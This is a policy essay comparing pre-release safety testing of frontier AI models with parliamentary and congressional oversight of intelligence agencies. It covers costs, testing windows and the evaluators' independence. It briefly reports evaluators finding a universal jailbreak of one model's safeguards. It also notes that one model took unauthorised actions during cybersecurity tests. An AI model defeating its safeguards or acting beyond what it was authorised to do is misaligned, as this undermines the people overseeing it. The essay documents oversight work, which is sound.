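AI agents work on a task for hours, so testing them costs far more. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in simulated computer networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At Anthropic's list prices, an attempt that used all of them would cost between $800 and $4,000 before discounts, depending on the mix of input and output. Three thousand such attempts would cost between $2.4 million and $12 million. An evaluator who can afford only ten attempts has about an even chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in 7 percent of attempts.

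Even 100 million tokens may be too few. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report published with the model, that performance kept improving up to the institute's limits, so the scores are a minimum estimate of what the model can do. UK AISI has since reported that raising such limits also changes how fast AI appears to be progressing.

Developers can spend much more on tests than overseers can. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older GPU, to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do this. Skill can make up for some of the difference. In six hours of expert work, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied.

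Evaluators also have to keep building harder tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to establish one through testing alone. Evaluators can't do much of that work in a short testing window, so they also need funding between releases.

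Public testing bodies started with very different budgets. The British government gave the taskforce that became UK AISI an initial £100 million in 2023, while the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Both figures are old and cover more than testing, so they are a poor guide to what either body can spend on testing a model today. But at list prices, the 3,000 long attempts described above could have used up the full $10 million.

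### How long evaluators get before release

UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model a week later. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests, according to Charnock and colleagues.

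No evaluator in the table below is known to have had 20 business days. The figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen), a compilation that an AI model researched and miclchen spot-checked. It lists only cases with a published duration, so it may not be representative. The dates for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 come from METR's separate summaries for each model (both METR, 2026). The entry for UK AISI and Mythos 5.1 comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

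| Model | Release in 2026 | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | UK AISI | None |
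| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | METR | Length not published; findings dated 23 September |

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Declining to give one was more useful than offering a weak reassurance, but the model went on sale without Apollo's findings.

UK AISI found a jailbreak that defeated an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept the institute from verifying the final ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Outside experts did attack the final version, and the safeguards reportedly blocked every serious jailbreak they had found and verified, but OpenAI organised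 that work and reported the result itself. A longer testing window might have left time to correct the configuration and test again.

METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, which allowed only a small number of tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR concluded the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's own assessment that the risk from automated AI research was low. Since much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, this agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent investigations. METR also said its work was not meant to verify whether the model stayed below any of Anthropic's risk thresholds.

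### What eleven weeks added

In a longer study at Anthropic, METR evaluators had time to hold about 15 interviews and study internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

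METR was able to challenge one of Anthropic's interpretations. In September, Anthropic had described its Mythos Preview model as a one-time jump in capability, with no lasting increase in the pace of progress. Using the same capability index, METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A single large jump during that year would also raise the average rate, so the two accounts may partly describe the same data. METR could at least test other ways of analysing the data, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

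Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the extra weeks did not give METR unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The extra time also did not let readers check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

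### Who pays for the tests

METR took no payment from Anthropic for this study or for its tests of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic did supply free tokens for the longer study, and OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators about $400,000 of computing credits. Free tokens let a nonprofit do work it could not otherwise afford, but the company can then set the size of the investigation and make the next one unaffordable by withholding them.

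Fees give an evaluator more reason to please the company, because it may lose income as well as access if it publishes a harsh report. An evaluator that refuses fees can still lack independence in other ways. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 before METR approved the final text. Readers therefore need to know whether the company paid, who supplied the computing power, and who could change the wording.

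Public funding frees an evaluator from financial dependence on the developer, but makes it dependent on a government, as Britain's intelligence committee has long been for its budget. Public funding also doesn't guarantee access. UK AISI did not need Anthropic's money, but Anthropic could still decline to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, the institute had disclosed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during the institute's hacking tests. Anthropic then paused some external cybersecurity evaluations, but nobody has publicly established that this was why the institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before release.

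### What testing costs developers

Developers have reasonable objections to longer tests, because their staff have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that the few employees with relevant experience may already be busy. The 15 interviews at Anthropic probably took little staff time compared with gathering the data and reviewing the report for secrets.

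Delaying a release for testing can cost a developer more than the testing itself. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, gaps of twelve and ten weeks. If testing began only once a model was finished, 20 business days would take up a third or more of each gap. Delay may also hurt the public. OpenAI argued that releasing GPT-5.6 broadly would help defenders, because its tests suggested the model was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

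Several evaluators may also want the same model at once, as UK AISI, CAISI and Apollo Research did with Opus 4.6. Each may need its own accounts, briefings and version of the model. Scale AI, which sells data services to AI developers, and CAISI's predecessor have offered a partial remedy in which developers could test a model once and share the results with several government institutes. This suits routine measurements, but for less familiar dangers it would give every institute the same blind spots, whereas an institute running its own tests might well notice what another had missed.

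### Ways to save time and money

Standard terms would save companies and evaluators time in negotiation, which is why Charnock and colleagues recommend following emerging standards. A standard contract could settle confidentiality, computing credits and publication before a model is ready. But it would do little to help when the release date is already too close, and developers could cite a weak standard as a reason to refuse anything beyond it.

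Charnock and colleagues also suggest a named liaison inside the company, who could check that evaluators have the right version of the model. This might have prevented the problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards. Evaluators should still be able to contact other employees directly, since a liaison who controls every conversation can keep them away from awkward information.

Pooled funding would make an evaluator's income depend less on its verdict. Developers could contribute money and computing credits to a fund, and an independent board could choose the evaluators. Funders are already pooling money for AI safety through the Alignment Project, which UK AISI announced. By February 2026, its coalition had raised £27 million and was supporting 60 projects. Those projects are research, though, and a fund for testing would still need developers to give its evaluators access.

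UK AISI has also released a tool that makes better use of a fixed computing budget by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough and continuing where uncertainty remains high. If a model fails 30 of its first 300 queries, the evaluator already knows that the failure rate is roughly 7 to 14 percent and can use the remaining queries elsewhere. The tool saves far fewer queries when faults are rare, because showing that a fault is rare requires a long run of clean results.

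Testing throughout development is the most promising way to gain time without delaying a release. In 2024 UK AISI proposed testing models during training if they surpassed the previous best, and again after significant changes to a released system. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development. Evaluators who start early can build new tests while the company can still change the model or its safeguards. They can also examine a model the company is already using internally.

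A model may change after it is tested. METR's findings on Mythos 5.2 concerned an early snapshot and were nearly seven weeks old when Anthropic released the model. A company could largely address this by giving evaluators a few days to repeat their most important tests on the final version and telling them what had changed since the snapshot.

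## How did Britain's intelligence committee gain access, and where was it refused?

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has had more than thirty years to learn how its access works in practice, while most AI overseers have had only a few. The committee, whose nine members come from both houses of Parliament, started in 1994 with weak rights and gained stronger ones in 2013. It then used those rights in an inquiry that documented hundreds of cases in which British officers cooperated with foreign services despite signs that prisoners were being mistreated. But it had to close the inquiry early because the government would not let it question most of the witnesses it wanted.

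### What the 1994 Act allowed

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 created the committee to examine the spending, administration and policy of three agencies: MI5, which handles domestic security; MI6 (officially the Secret Intelligence Service), which works abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The Act left out operations, so the committee had no clear right to ask what an agency had done in a particular case. The Prime Minister appointed the members, could replace them, and received their reports before Parliament did.

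When the committee asked an agency for information, the agency's own head first decided whether to provide it and had to explain any refusal. The head could refuse if the information was sensitive and, in the head's opinion, unsafe to share. "Sensitive" covered sources, methods, any particular operation and anything from a foreign government that objected to its release, which included most of what an investigator would want. A Secretary of State (a senior cabinet minister) could overrule the head's refusal in the public interest, and could also forbid disclosure, though not for reasons of national security alone.

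Agency heads seldom used their power to withhold information, according to the government's explanatory notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. The committee's bigger problem was that it depended on briefings. For example, the heads of MI6 and the Joint Intelligence Committee regularly briefed it during the Iraq War, according to the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee*. When the committee wanted documents, the agencies searched their own files, and the committee couldn't tell whether they had missed something.

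In July 2007 the committee reported on rendition, moving a prisoner between countries outside the normal legal process. After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA used it to take suspects to prisons where interrogators tortured some of them. The committee found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in such operations.

A court case soon undermined that finding. In 2008 Binyam Mohamed, a British resident held at Guantánamo Bay, asked the High Court in London to make the government hand over evidence for his defence. The case brought out 42 documents that the committee had never received, although it had examined his treatment. They included American reports to British intelligence about what had happened to him as a prisoner in Pakistan in 2002. The committee had no other records to check the agencies' answers against, so it could not have detected that documents were missing,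 whether an agency had withheld them on purpose or failed to find them. The judges could order disclosure, although they were considering only one man's case.

### What changed in 2013

The *Justice and Security Act 2013* rewrote the committee's powers. The table compares it with the earlier law.

| | 1994 Act | 2013 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What may the committee examine? | Spending, administration and policy of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ | The same, plus operations within limits, and other intelligence work listed in a memorandum |
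| Who chooses its members? | The Prime Minister | Parliament, from the Prime Minister's nominees; the members elect their chair |
| Who may refuse it information? | Agency heads or a Secretary of State | Only a Secretary of State |
| Who presents its reports to Parliament? | The Prime Minister, after removing harmful material | The committee, after removing what the Prime Minister considers harmful |

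The Intelligence and Security Committee also began to see more primary evidence, including "primary material held within the Agencies", according to its *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014).

An agency head who wants to keep a file from the committee must now persuade a minister, and MPs can question that minister about the refusal. The minister may refuse if the information is sensitive, under much the same broad definition as before, and national security requires keeping it from the committee. The minister may also refuse if they would think it proper to withhold the same information from an ordinary select committee, a cross-party committee that scrutinises a government department. Moving the veto to ministers was a gain for the committee, but it helps much less when the file concerns a minister's own decision.

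The government has a good reason for protecting information that other countries share, since an ally whose secrets appear in a British report may stop sending them. But this protection can also cover evidence about joint operations, including any abuse by the ally. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) notes that almost every aspect of intelligence work relies on or benefits from cooperation with other countries.

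The 2013 Act added operations to the committee's remit, but the committee can consider a particular operation only if:

- it and the Prime Minister agree that the matter is of significant national interest and not part of a continuing operation;
- the Prime Minister asks it to; or
- it limits itself to information that the agencies or a government department provide voluntarily.

When the committee relies on volunteered information, it has no right of access, because the legal duty to disclose does not apply. Keeping overseers out of live operations protects the people involved and keeps the committee from later judging a decision it had influenced. But the committee cannot decide for itself that an operation is over, and operations against a terrorist group can continue for years.

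The committee has rights to information and may take evidence on oath, but it can't order anyone to appear. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government would let it summon witnesses and punish intelligence staff who mislead it. Dan Jarvis, a minister at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, replied that the 2013 Act was designed to give the committee the access it needs while protecting national security, and that current arrangements "remain fit for purpose" (Jarvis, 2026, *Intelligence and Security Committee*).

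### Guidance that became law for one committee

Edward Osmotherly, a civil servant, drafted guidance in 1980 for officials who give evidence to select committees. Successive governments have revised the guidance, which is still known as the Osmotherly Rules. It tells officials that they speak on behalf of ministers, that ministers decide which officials attend, and that officials should not reveal their private advice to ministers. The reasoning is that ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, and that officials might advise them less frankly if they expected to defend that advice in public.

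Parliament has never approved these rules. An ordinary select committee can reject them and formally order an official to attend, but committees rarely do so and have little power to enforce the order.

The 2013 Act gave the Osmotherly Rules legal force only for the Intelligence and Security Committee. A minister who wants to refuse the committee information on the ground that a select committee wouldn't get it either must "have regard to" official guidance on select committees. That guidance includes the Osmotherly Rules, according to the Act's explanatory notes. The minister must consider the rules but may still disclose more than they suggest. The committee cannot set the rules aside and has no power of summons.

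Parliament created the committee because ordinary committees are not equipped to handle secret material routinely. Its members are subject to the Official Secrets Act, and it has vetted staff and secure computers. Yet a minister can refuse it a document on the grounds that an ordinary committee would not be allowed to see it, even if the reason has nothing to do with national security.

### Missing papers and missing witnesses

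In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had joined Islamic State in Syria. The government said Khan had been planning attacks on Britain and that the strike was self-defence. The committee read the intelligence about Khan and agreed in an April 2017 report that he posed a very serious threat.

But the government withheld from the committee key papers that officials had given ministers before the strike. Without them, the committee couldn't establish whether ministers had received an accurate account of the threat, or how they had weighed it against the alternatives. It could tell Parliament that Khan was dangerous, but not whether ministers had properly made the decision to kill him. The government had briefed the committee on that decision afterwards, but the papers were the primary evidence.

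The committee had much better access to documents in its inquiry into the treatment of detainees after 2001. The government had first given this task to a retired judge, Sir Peter Gibson, but ended that inquiry in 2012 because of new police investigations. It passed the work to the committee in December 2013. The committee and its staff reviewed about 40,000 original documents.

In June 2018 the committee reported 232 cases in which British personnel continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. It also found 28 cases in which the agencies suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations.

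Those 28 cases contradict the main finding of 2007, which is the best evidence that the committee's new access made a difference. By 2018 the committee also knew much better what to ask for, because lawsuits, police investigations and Gibson's preliminary work had brought a lot to light. But it could not have counted 232 cases without reading the files, and no agency had volunteered such a count.

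The committee also wanted to question the officers involved. The government let it question only senior staff, in line with the convention that they answer for their juniors, and refused 19 of the 23 witnesses it wanted from MI6. Files can show that an officer received a report of abuse and then sent more questions, but they may not show what the officer thought of the report, whether anyone objected, or who gave the order to continue. The committee decided that it could not complete a credible inquiry on those terms, so it stopped and published what it had. Its findings showed how often British officers had carried on despite the warning signs, but much less about who was responsible.

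Junior officers shouldn't take the blame for policies that other people set, and an inquiry could have treated them unfairly. But their evidence might well have shifted responsibility to more senior people. The 2013 Act also prevents witnesses' evidence from being used against them in court or disciplinary proceedings, unless they gave it in bad faith. According to the explanatory notes, this is meant to encourage witnesses to be "as full and frank as possible". In July 2019 the government decided not to hold another judge-led inquiry, which left the committee's incomplete account as the main official one.

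### A finished report that waited sixteen months

The committee can't publish a report until the Prime Minister has considered it. The agencies first check the draft for factual errors and then request redactions. The committee requires them to show how publication would cause damage. If it rejects a request and the agency still expects serious damage to national security, the agency's head must argue the case in person.

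The report then goes to the Prime Minister. If the Prime Minister, after consulting the committee, considers anything in it harmful to the agencies' work, the committee must remove it. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* provides no appeal. The committee marks each redaction with three asterisks, so readers can see where text is missing. It must also state whether it has removed anything on the Prime Minister's instructions.

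The Act sets no deadline for the Prime Minister's decision. The committee asks for an answer within ten days, but this is only a convention, according to the Institute for Government.

The delay to the committee's report on Russia showed the weakness of that convention. The committee finished the report in March 2019 and, after months of checks by the agencies, sent it to Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, on 17 October. Johnson had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved in early November for a general election. Downing Street said such checks normally took several weeks. The Institute for Government judges that the delay was "seemingly" about the committee's conclusions, not protecting secrets. The agencies had already checked the text, which supports that view, but nobody has published proof of Johnson's motive.

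Johnson cleared the report in December, soon after winning the election. By then the committee no longer existed, and the government did not set up a new one until July 2020. The new committee published the report that month. The lack of a committee therefore caused more of the sixteen-month delay than Johnson's decision on the text did.

The delay did not change the findings, but it kept them from voters during an election. The committee had found that the government had not properly looked for Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. When the committee asked MI5 for written evidence at the start of the inquiry, MI5 initially sent six lines. Stronger rights to documents would not have helped much, because nobody had made the assessment the committee was asking about.

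Johnson also failed to get his preferred chair, Chris Grayling. The new committee's members used their power under the 2013 Act to elect Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, instead. Johnson's government expelled Lewis from the parliamentary party for several months but couldn't remove him as chair, and he stayed until 2024.

### Fewer staff for a bigger job

A right to read thousands of documents is less useful to an overseer without the staff to read them. The committee's staff and budget shrank while the organisations it oversees grew, according to figures in its annual report for 2023–2025.

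| | 2013 | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's staff posts | 15.1 | 9 |
| Committee's annual budget | £1.84 million | £1.425 million |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation's staff | Just over 50 | 116 |
| National Security Secretariat's staff | Just over 100 | More than 233 |
| Homeland Security Group's staff | Just over 500 | 1,229 |

The cut to the committee's budget is 23 percent before adjusting for inflation. Over roughly the same period, annual spending by the bodies it oversees rose by £3 billion. The committee also had trouble filling its existing posts, partly because its staff had less flexible working conditions than other civil servants. For a time it had fewer staff than at any point in over 20 years.

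The Cabinet Office set the Intelligence and Security Committee's budget and employs its staff. The committee, in turn, oversees two parts of the Cabinet Office, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat. Both sides agreed in 2013 that this arrangement was untenable. The committee hoped to move its staff to Parliament, but this was impossible, and it accepted promises that the Cabinet Office would not interfere. The committee reports that the Cabinet Office has "completely ignored" these promises in recent years and put the committee's staff under "exceptional pressure". In March 2024 the committee's members voted unanimously to seek an independent office.

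This is the committee's own account, and a public body that wants more money has a reason to describe its situation as desperate. But its staff numbers are specific, and the Deputy Prime Minister agreed in 2024 to give it 15 extra posts, so ministers evidently accepted that it was short of people. Lewis (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, told MPs that when he chaired the committee, it was also particularly concerned about the department's "dominant role" in its affairs.

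Elections also interrupt the committee's work. All members lose their places when Parliament dissolves, and a new committee cannot form until the Prime Minister nominates its members. After the dissolution of May 2024, Britain had no Intelligence and Security Committee for six and a half months. The committee published no annual report that year. In November 2023 it had completed a report on the threat from Iran, but the pre-publication checks were still unfinished in March 2025.

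The committee has also lost oversight of some intelligence work because the memorandum that lists the bodies it oversees dates from 2013. Since 2018, the government has spread national security work to departments such as education and business but has not added their new teams to the list. One of these teams, the Investment Security Unit, advises on security risks from foreign investment. The unit later moved into the National Security Secretariat, which the committee oversees, but the Commons business committee kept responsibility for scrutinising it. The business committee can't routinely read classified documents.

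The Prime Minister and the committee have to agree on any change to the memorandum, so the government can limit the committee's reach by leaving it unchanged. A 2023 law required the government to consider updating the memorandum. On 28 May 2024, officials wrote to say that they had begun doing so and to invite the committee's views. Parliament had already stopped sitting for the election, and the committee ceased to exist two days after the letter.

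### The reset of 2025 and the Mandelson papers

Relations improved after a new committee formed in December 2024. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, immediately invited its members to a meeting. The committee had met the Prime Minister every year until 2014, but not once in the decade since. In May 2025, officials confirmed in writing that the committee would get the 15 extra posts. Only weeks earlier, the Cabinet Office had cut the committee's budget again, to £1.363 million.

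An independent office will probably require a change to the 2013 Act. When the committee published its complaints in December 2025, Starmer (2025), in *Intelligence and Security Committee Annual Report 2023 to 2025*, thanked it for its "independent and important oversight" but did not respond to the complaints. The review of the memorandum continued into 2026. When asked in April about the memorandum and the promised resources, Jarvis said Cabinet Office officials engage "routinely and constructively" with the committee.

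By then the House of Commons had given the committee the new and unusual job of deciding which sensitive papers the government could withhold from MPs. The papers concerned the appointment of Peter Mandelson, a former cabinet minister, who had served as ambassador to the United States in 2025. After revelations about his links to the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, MPs voted on 4 February 2026 to demand the papers through a Humble Address, a formal request to the monarch that governments treat as binding. The government agreed to let the committee rule on those that involved national security or relations with other countries.

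This reversed the usual arrangement, in which the Prime Minister decides what the committee must remove from its own reports. The committee negotiated a procedure with the Cabinet Office and issued public statements about the talks. One followed a meeting on 26 February, which the Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) said was meant to ensure "maximum" transparency. On 5 March the committee considered its first document and approved the one proposed redaction. According to the committee, publishing the document in full would have harmed national security or international relations.

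The committee can still use its new power only on the papers it receives. Officials review the papers first and refer only those that may need redaction on these grounds. The police can also ask the government to hold papers back to protect an investigation, and the committee has no say over those requests.

The government published papers in March and June. On 5 November Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's most senior official, told the committee that the police had cleared some of the documents they had asked the government to withhold. Officials would check whether any of these needed to go to the committee. Others would remain unpublished until they no longer posed a risk to the investigation.

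More papers came out on 26 November. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026), Thornberry, who chairs the committee, responded that questions remained, including why Mandelson had been able to hold unrecorded meetings with the technology company Palantir while he was ambassador. The Humble Address can make the government hand over documents, but if nobody took notes at those meetings, MPs will have to rely on what the participants choose to tell them.

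## What did restricted briefings do to accountability in the US Congress?

Restricted briefings let presidents say that Congress knew about a secret programme, although the few members who knew could do little to check or stop it. In the two best-documented cases, warrantless surveillance and CIA interrogation, about four years or more passed between the first briefing of a few leaders and the first of a full committee.

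### How eight people came to stand in for Congress

Until the mid-1970s, Congress left oversight of the intelligence agencies largely to a few senior members, who heard about secret operations in short oral briefings. Then investigations in both houses exposed assassination plots, illegal opening of mail and an FBI campaign against Martin Luther King. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

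The agencies went on briefing only the leaders about some operations, and the leaders mostly accepted it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, recalled that President Carter told him about some matters without telling the other members, and that he and the senior Republican kept some of these to themselves. In April 1980, Carter didn't tell even Bayh before American forces tried and failed to rescue hostages in Iran. Bayh was furious and suggested that future presidents tell a small group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

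Congress adopted a version of this idea later that year. A president must normally tell both intelligence committees about a covert action, an operation meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American role, before it starts. The 1980 law lets the President tell only eight people: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. They are known as the Gang of Eight. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* sets out the conditions. The President must:

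- determine that the restriction is essential to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States";
- give reasons for it;
- give the two committee chairs signed copies of the finding, the document that authorises the action;
- notify the eight before the action begins;
- tell them about any significant change.

The law also recognises that a president may claim constitutional authority to tell nobody beforehand, but it requires the president to inform the full committees later "in a timely fashion". So a president who told nobody in advance had to give Congress a fuller account afterwards than one who told eight people. Congress seems to have expected the restriction to last only a short time. The law's sponsors said that the eight would decide when to tell their colleagues and that the committees would write procedures for doing so, but the committees' rules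 don't appear to contain any.

Congress tightened the arrangement twice. In 1991 it did so in response to the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan's officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to arm rebels in Nicaragua. Negotiators from both houses wrote in a report, which was not part of the law, that presidents should use the Gang of Eight only for covert actions of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" and should restrict knowledge of those actions just as strictly within their own administration.

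In 2010 Congress required presidents to give written reasons for restricting a briefing. Within 180 days, they must also give every member of the two committees either access to the finding or a statement of why it must remain restricted. Presidents can still prolong the secrecy, but the other members learn that the finding exists and can ask about it. The House committee had wanted to let the committees decide who would be briefed, but President Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and the House accepted the Senate's milder changes.

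Agencies also give narrower "Gang of Four" briefings, which have no basis in statute. Officials brief only the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, usually about intelligence collection rather than covert action. The law requires agencies to keep the full committees informed of such activities, "with due regard" for protecting sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. Agencies rely on that phrase to justify the practice. Critics call it unlawful because Congress wrote a procedure for limiting notice of covert actions but not of other activities. The President's duties to the Gang of Eight, including the 180-day review, do not clearly apply to Gang of Four briefings.

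### What a member can do after the briefing

Suppose an official tells a senator that an agency is reading Americans' emails without warrants. The senator has to judge whether this is legal, whether it works and whether a less intrusive method would do. Normally a lawyer on the committee's staff would read the legal opinion, a technical expert would ask what the filters catch, and an investigator would compare the briefing with earlier ones. In a restricted briefing, the senator typically has to do all of this alone and without notes. Silvestre Reyes, a former chair of the House committee, said that under President George W. Bush the administration and the agencies "called the shots" and he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to such briefings.

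After a restricted briefing, the senator can raise objections with the officials who made the decision, but anything stronger requires other members' support. A committee has to vote to issue a subpoena or cut a budget, and its members can't sensibly vote on a programme they have never heard of. Even the Senate's procedure for publishing a secret over the President's objection begins with a committee vote.

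Some of this silence is customary. According to the Congressional Research Service, arguably nothing in statute stops the leaders from sharing what they hear with their own committees, and they have occasionally done so. But officials decide how much to say at the next briefing, so a leader who tells colleagues has reason to fear being told less.

### The surveillance programme and a letter in a sealed envelope

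In October 2001 President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court's permission. The programme also collected records of Americans' calls and emails in bulk. The White House briefed only a few leaders, even though the programme was not a covert action and so the 1980 rule did not cover it.

Those who attended the early briefings disagree about what was said. Bob Graham, then chair of the Senate committee, said in 2005 that he had left with the impression that the technology was changing, not the policy, and that nobody had mentioned eavesdropping on Americans without warrants. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, has maintained that he described the programme fully. Without a shared record, outsiders can't determine whether Hayden left something out or Graham misunderstood him.

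On 17 July 2003, after a briefing, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand to raise his concerns. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure rooms as proof of what he had said.

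The programme continued. Rockefeller published the letter in December 2005, after the New York Times had revealed part of the programme. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, replied that Rockefeller had repeatedly told Cheney he supported the programme. Roberts added that senators have many ways to influence a president and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Rockefeller could have pressed harder, for example by demanding that the whole committee hear the same briefing. But the letter shows that he recognised the problem more than two years before saying so became politically useful.

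### Briefings about CIA interrogation

In August 2002, the CIA began using what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, which included waterboarding (a form of simulated drowning), on a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah. It told members of Congress about the techniques only after interrogators had used them, briefing the leaders of the House committee on 4 September and those of the Senate committee on 27 September.

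| | Warrantless surveillance | CIA interrogation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2001 | August 2002 |
| First known briefing of committee leaders | 25 October 2001 | 4 September 2002 (House); 27 September 2002 (Senate) |
| First briefing of a full committee | May 2006 | 6 September 2006 (Senate) |
| What had prompted wider disclosure | A newspaper had revealed the programme | President Bush was about to acknowledge it that day |

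Graham asked the CIA for more information after his briefing. He was due to give up the chair in January 2003, and the agency put off further briefings until he had gone. The Center for Public Integrity (2014), citing the Senate committee's later study of CIA records, reported that the agency's liaison to Congress wrote in an internal email of wanting to "get off the hook on the cheap". The CIA acknowledged making some inaccurate statements about the programme over the years, but denied systematically and intentionally misleading Congress. Such a delay works because so few people know what to ask. If fifteen senators had heard the briefing, several would still have been on the committee in February to follow it up.

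Jane Harman became the House Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat in January 2003. After her first briefing on the CIA's interrogation techniques, she wrote to the agency's top lawyer on 10 February. She asked whether the President had approved the techniques and urged the agency not to destroy its videotapes of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation. The reply did not answer her question about the President, and the CIA destroyed the tapes in November 2005. They were the most important primary evidence in the case, but Harman had no power on her own to make the agency preserve them.

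In 2009, politicians argued over what the first briefings had covered. Nancy Pelosi, who had attended the House briefing and was by then Speaker, said that officials had described waterboarding as legal but told her they were not using it. Porter Goss, the Republican who attended with her, said they had both understood that the CIA would use the techniques. The CIA's list of briefings supported Goss's account, but CIA director Leon Panetta told Congress that the list was based on notes and recollections that might not be accurate.

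Graham then showed that the list contained errors. The CIA had told him that it briefed him on four dates in 2002, but his detailed diary recorded no briefing on three of them, and the agency conceded that he was right. The diary couldn't settle a disagreement about what officials had said on 27 September. Graham said that nobody had mentioned waterboarding, while Richard Shelby, the Republican who attended with him, remembered what purported to be a full account of the techniques.

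### How a briefing becomes evidence of consent

The day after the New York Times revealed the surveillance programme, President Bush defended it in a radio address, pointing out that officials had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times. This was true, and it implied that Congress had accepted the programme. Hayden later told a group of inspectors general that no member at those briefings had suggested that the NSA should stop.

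In March 2004 the White House apparently tried to get consent more directly. The Justice Department had refused to certify that part of the surveillance programme was legal, and on 10 March officials called the congressional leaders to a meeting. Bush renewed the programme the next day without the department's approval. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House's lawyer, testified in 2007 that the leaders had agreed it should continue. Pelosi and Rockefeller denied this. Gonzales had written his own notes within days of the meeting, but no agreed record existed to settle the matter.

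Even if Gonzales was right, the leaders had no power to approve anything. The 1980 legislation states that Congress does not have to approve a covert action before it begins, and a few leaders can't waive a surveillance law that both houses passed. Their agreement still had political value, because any of them who later criticised the programme would have to explain why they had not objected at the briefing. Members who attend such briefings risk sharing the blame, but they would learn nothing if they refused. Rockefeller's sealed envelope was one way to reduce that risk, but it did not change the programme.

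### Do the defences hold up?

Defenders of restricted briefings say they protect secrets while keeping Congress involved. The argument is most persuasive for a short operation that could get people killed, such as a hostage rescue. One senior Republican senator said of the Iran mission that every additional person told increased the danger, and concluded, "To hell with the Congress." Members do sometimes leak. Senator Patrick Leahy left the intelligence committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see an unpublished draft report on Iran-Contra.

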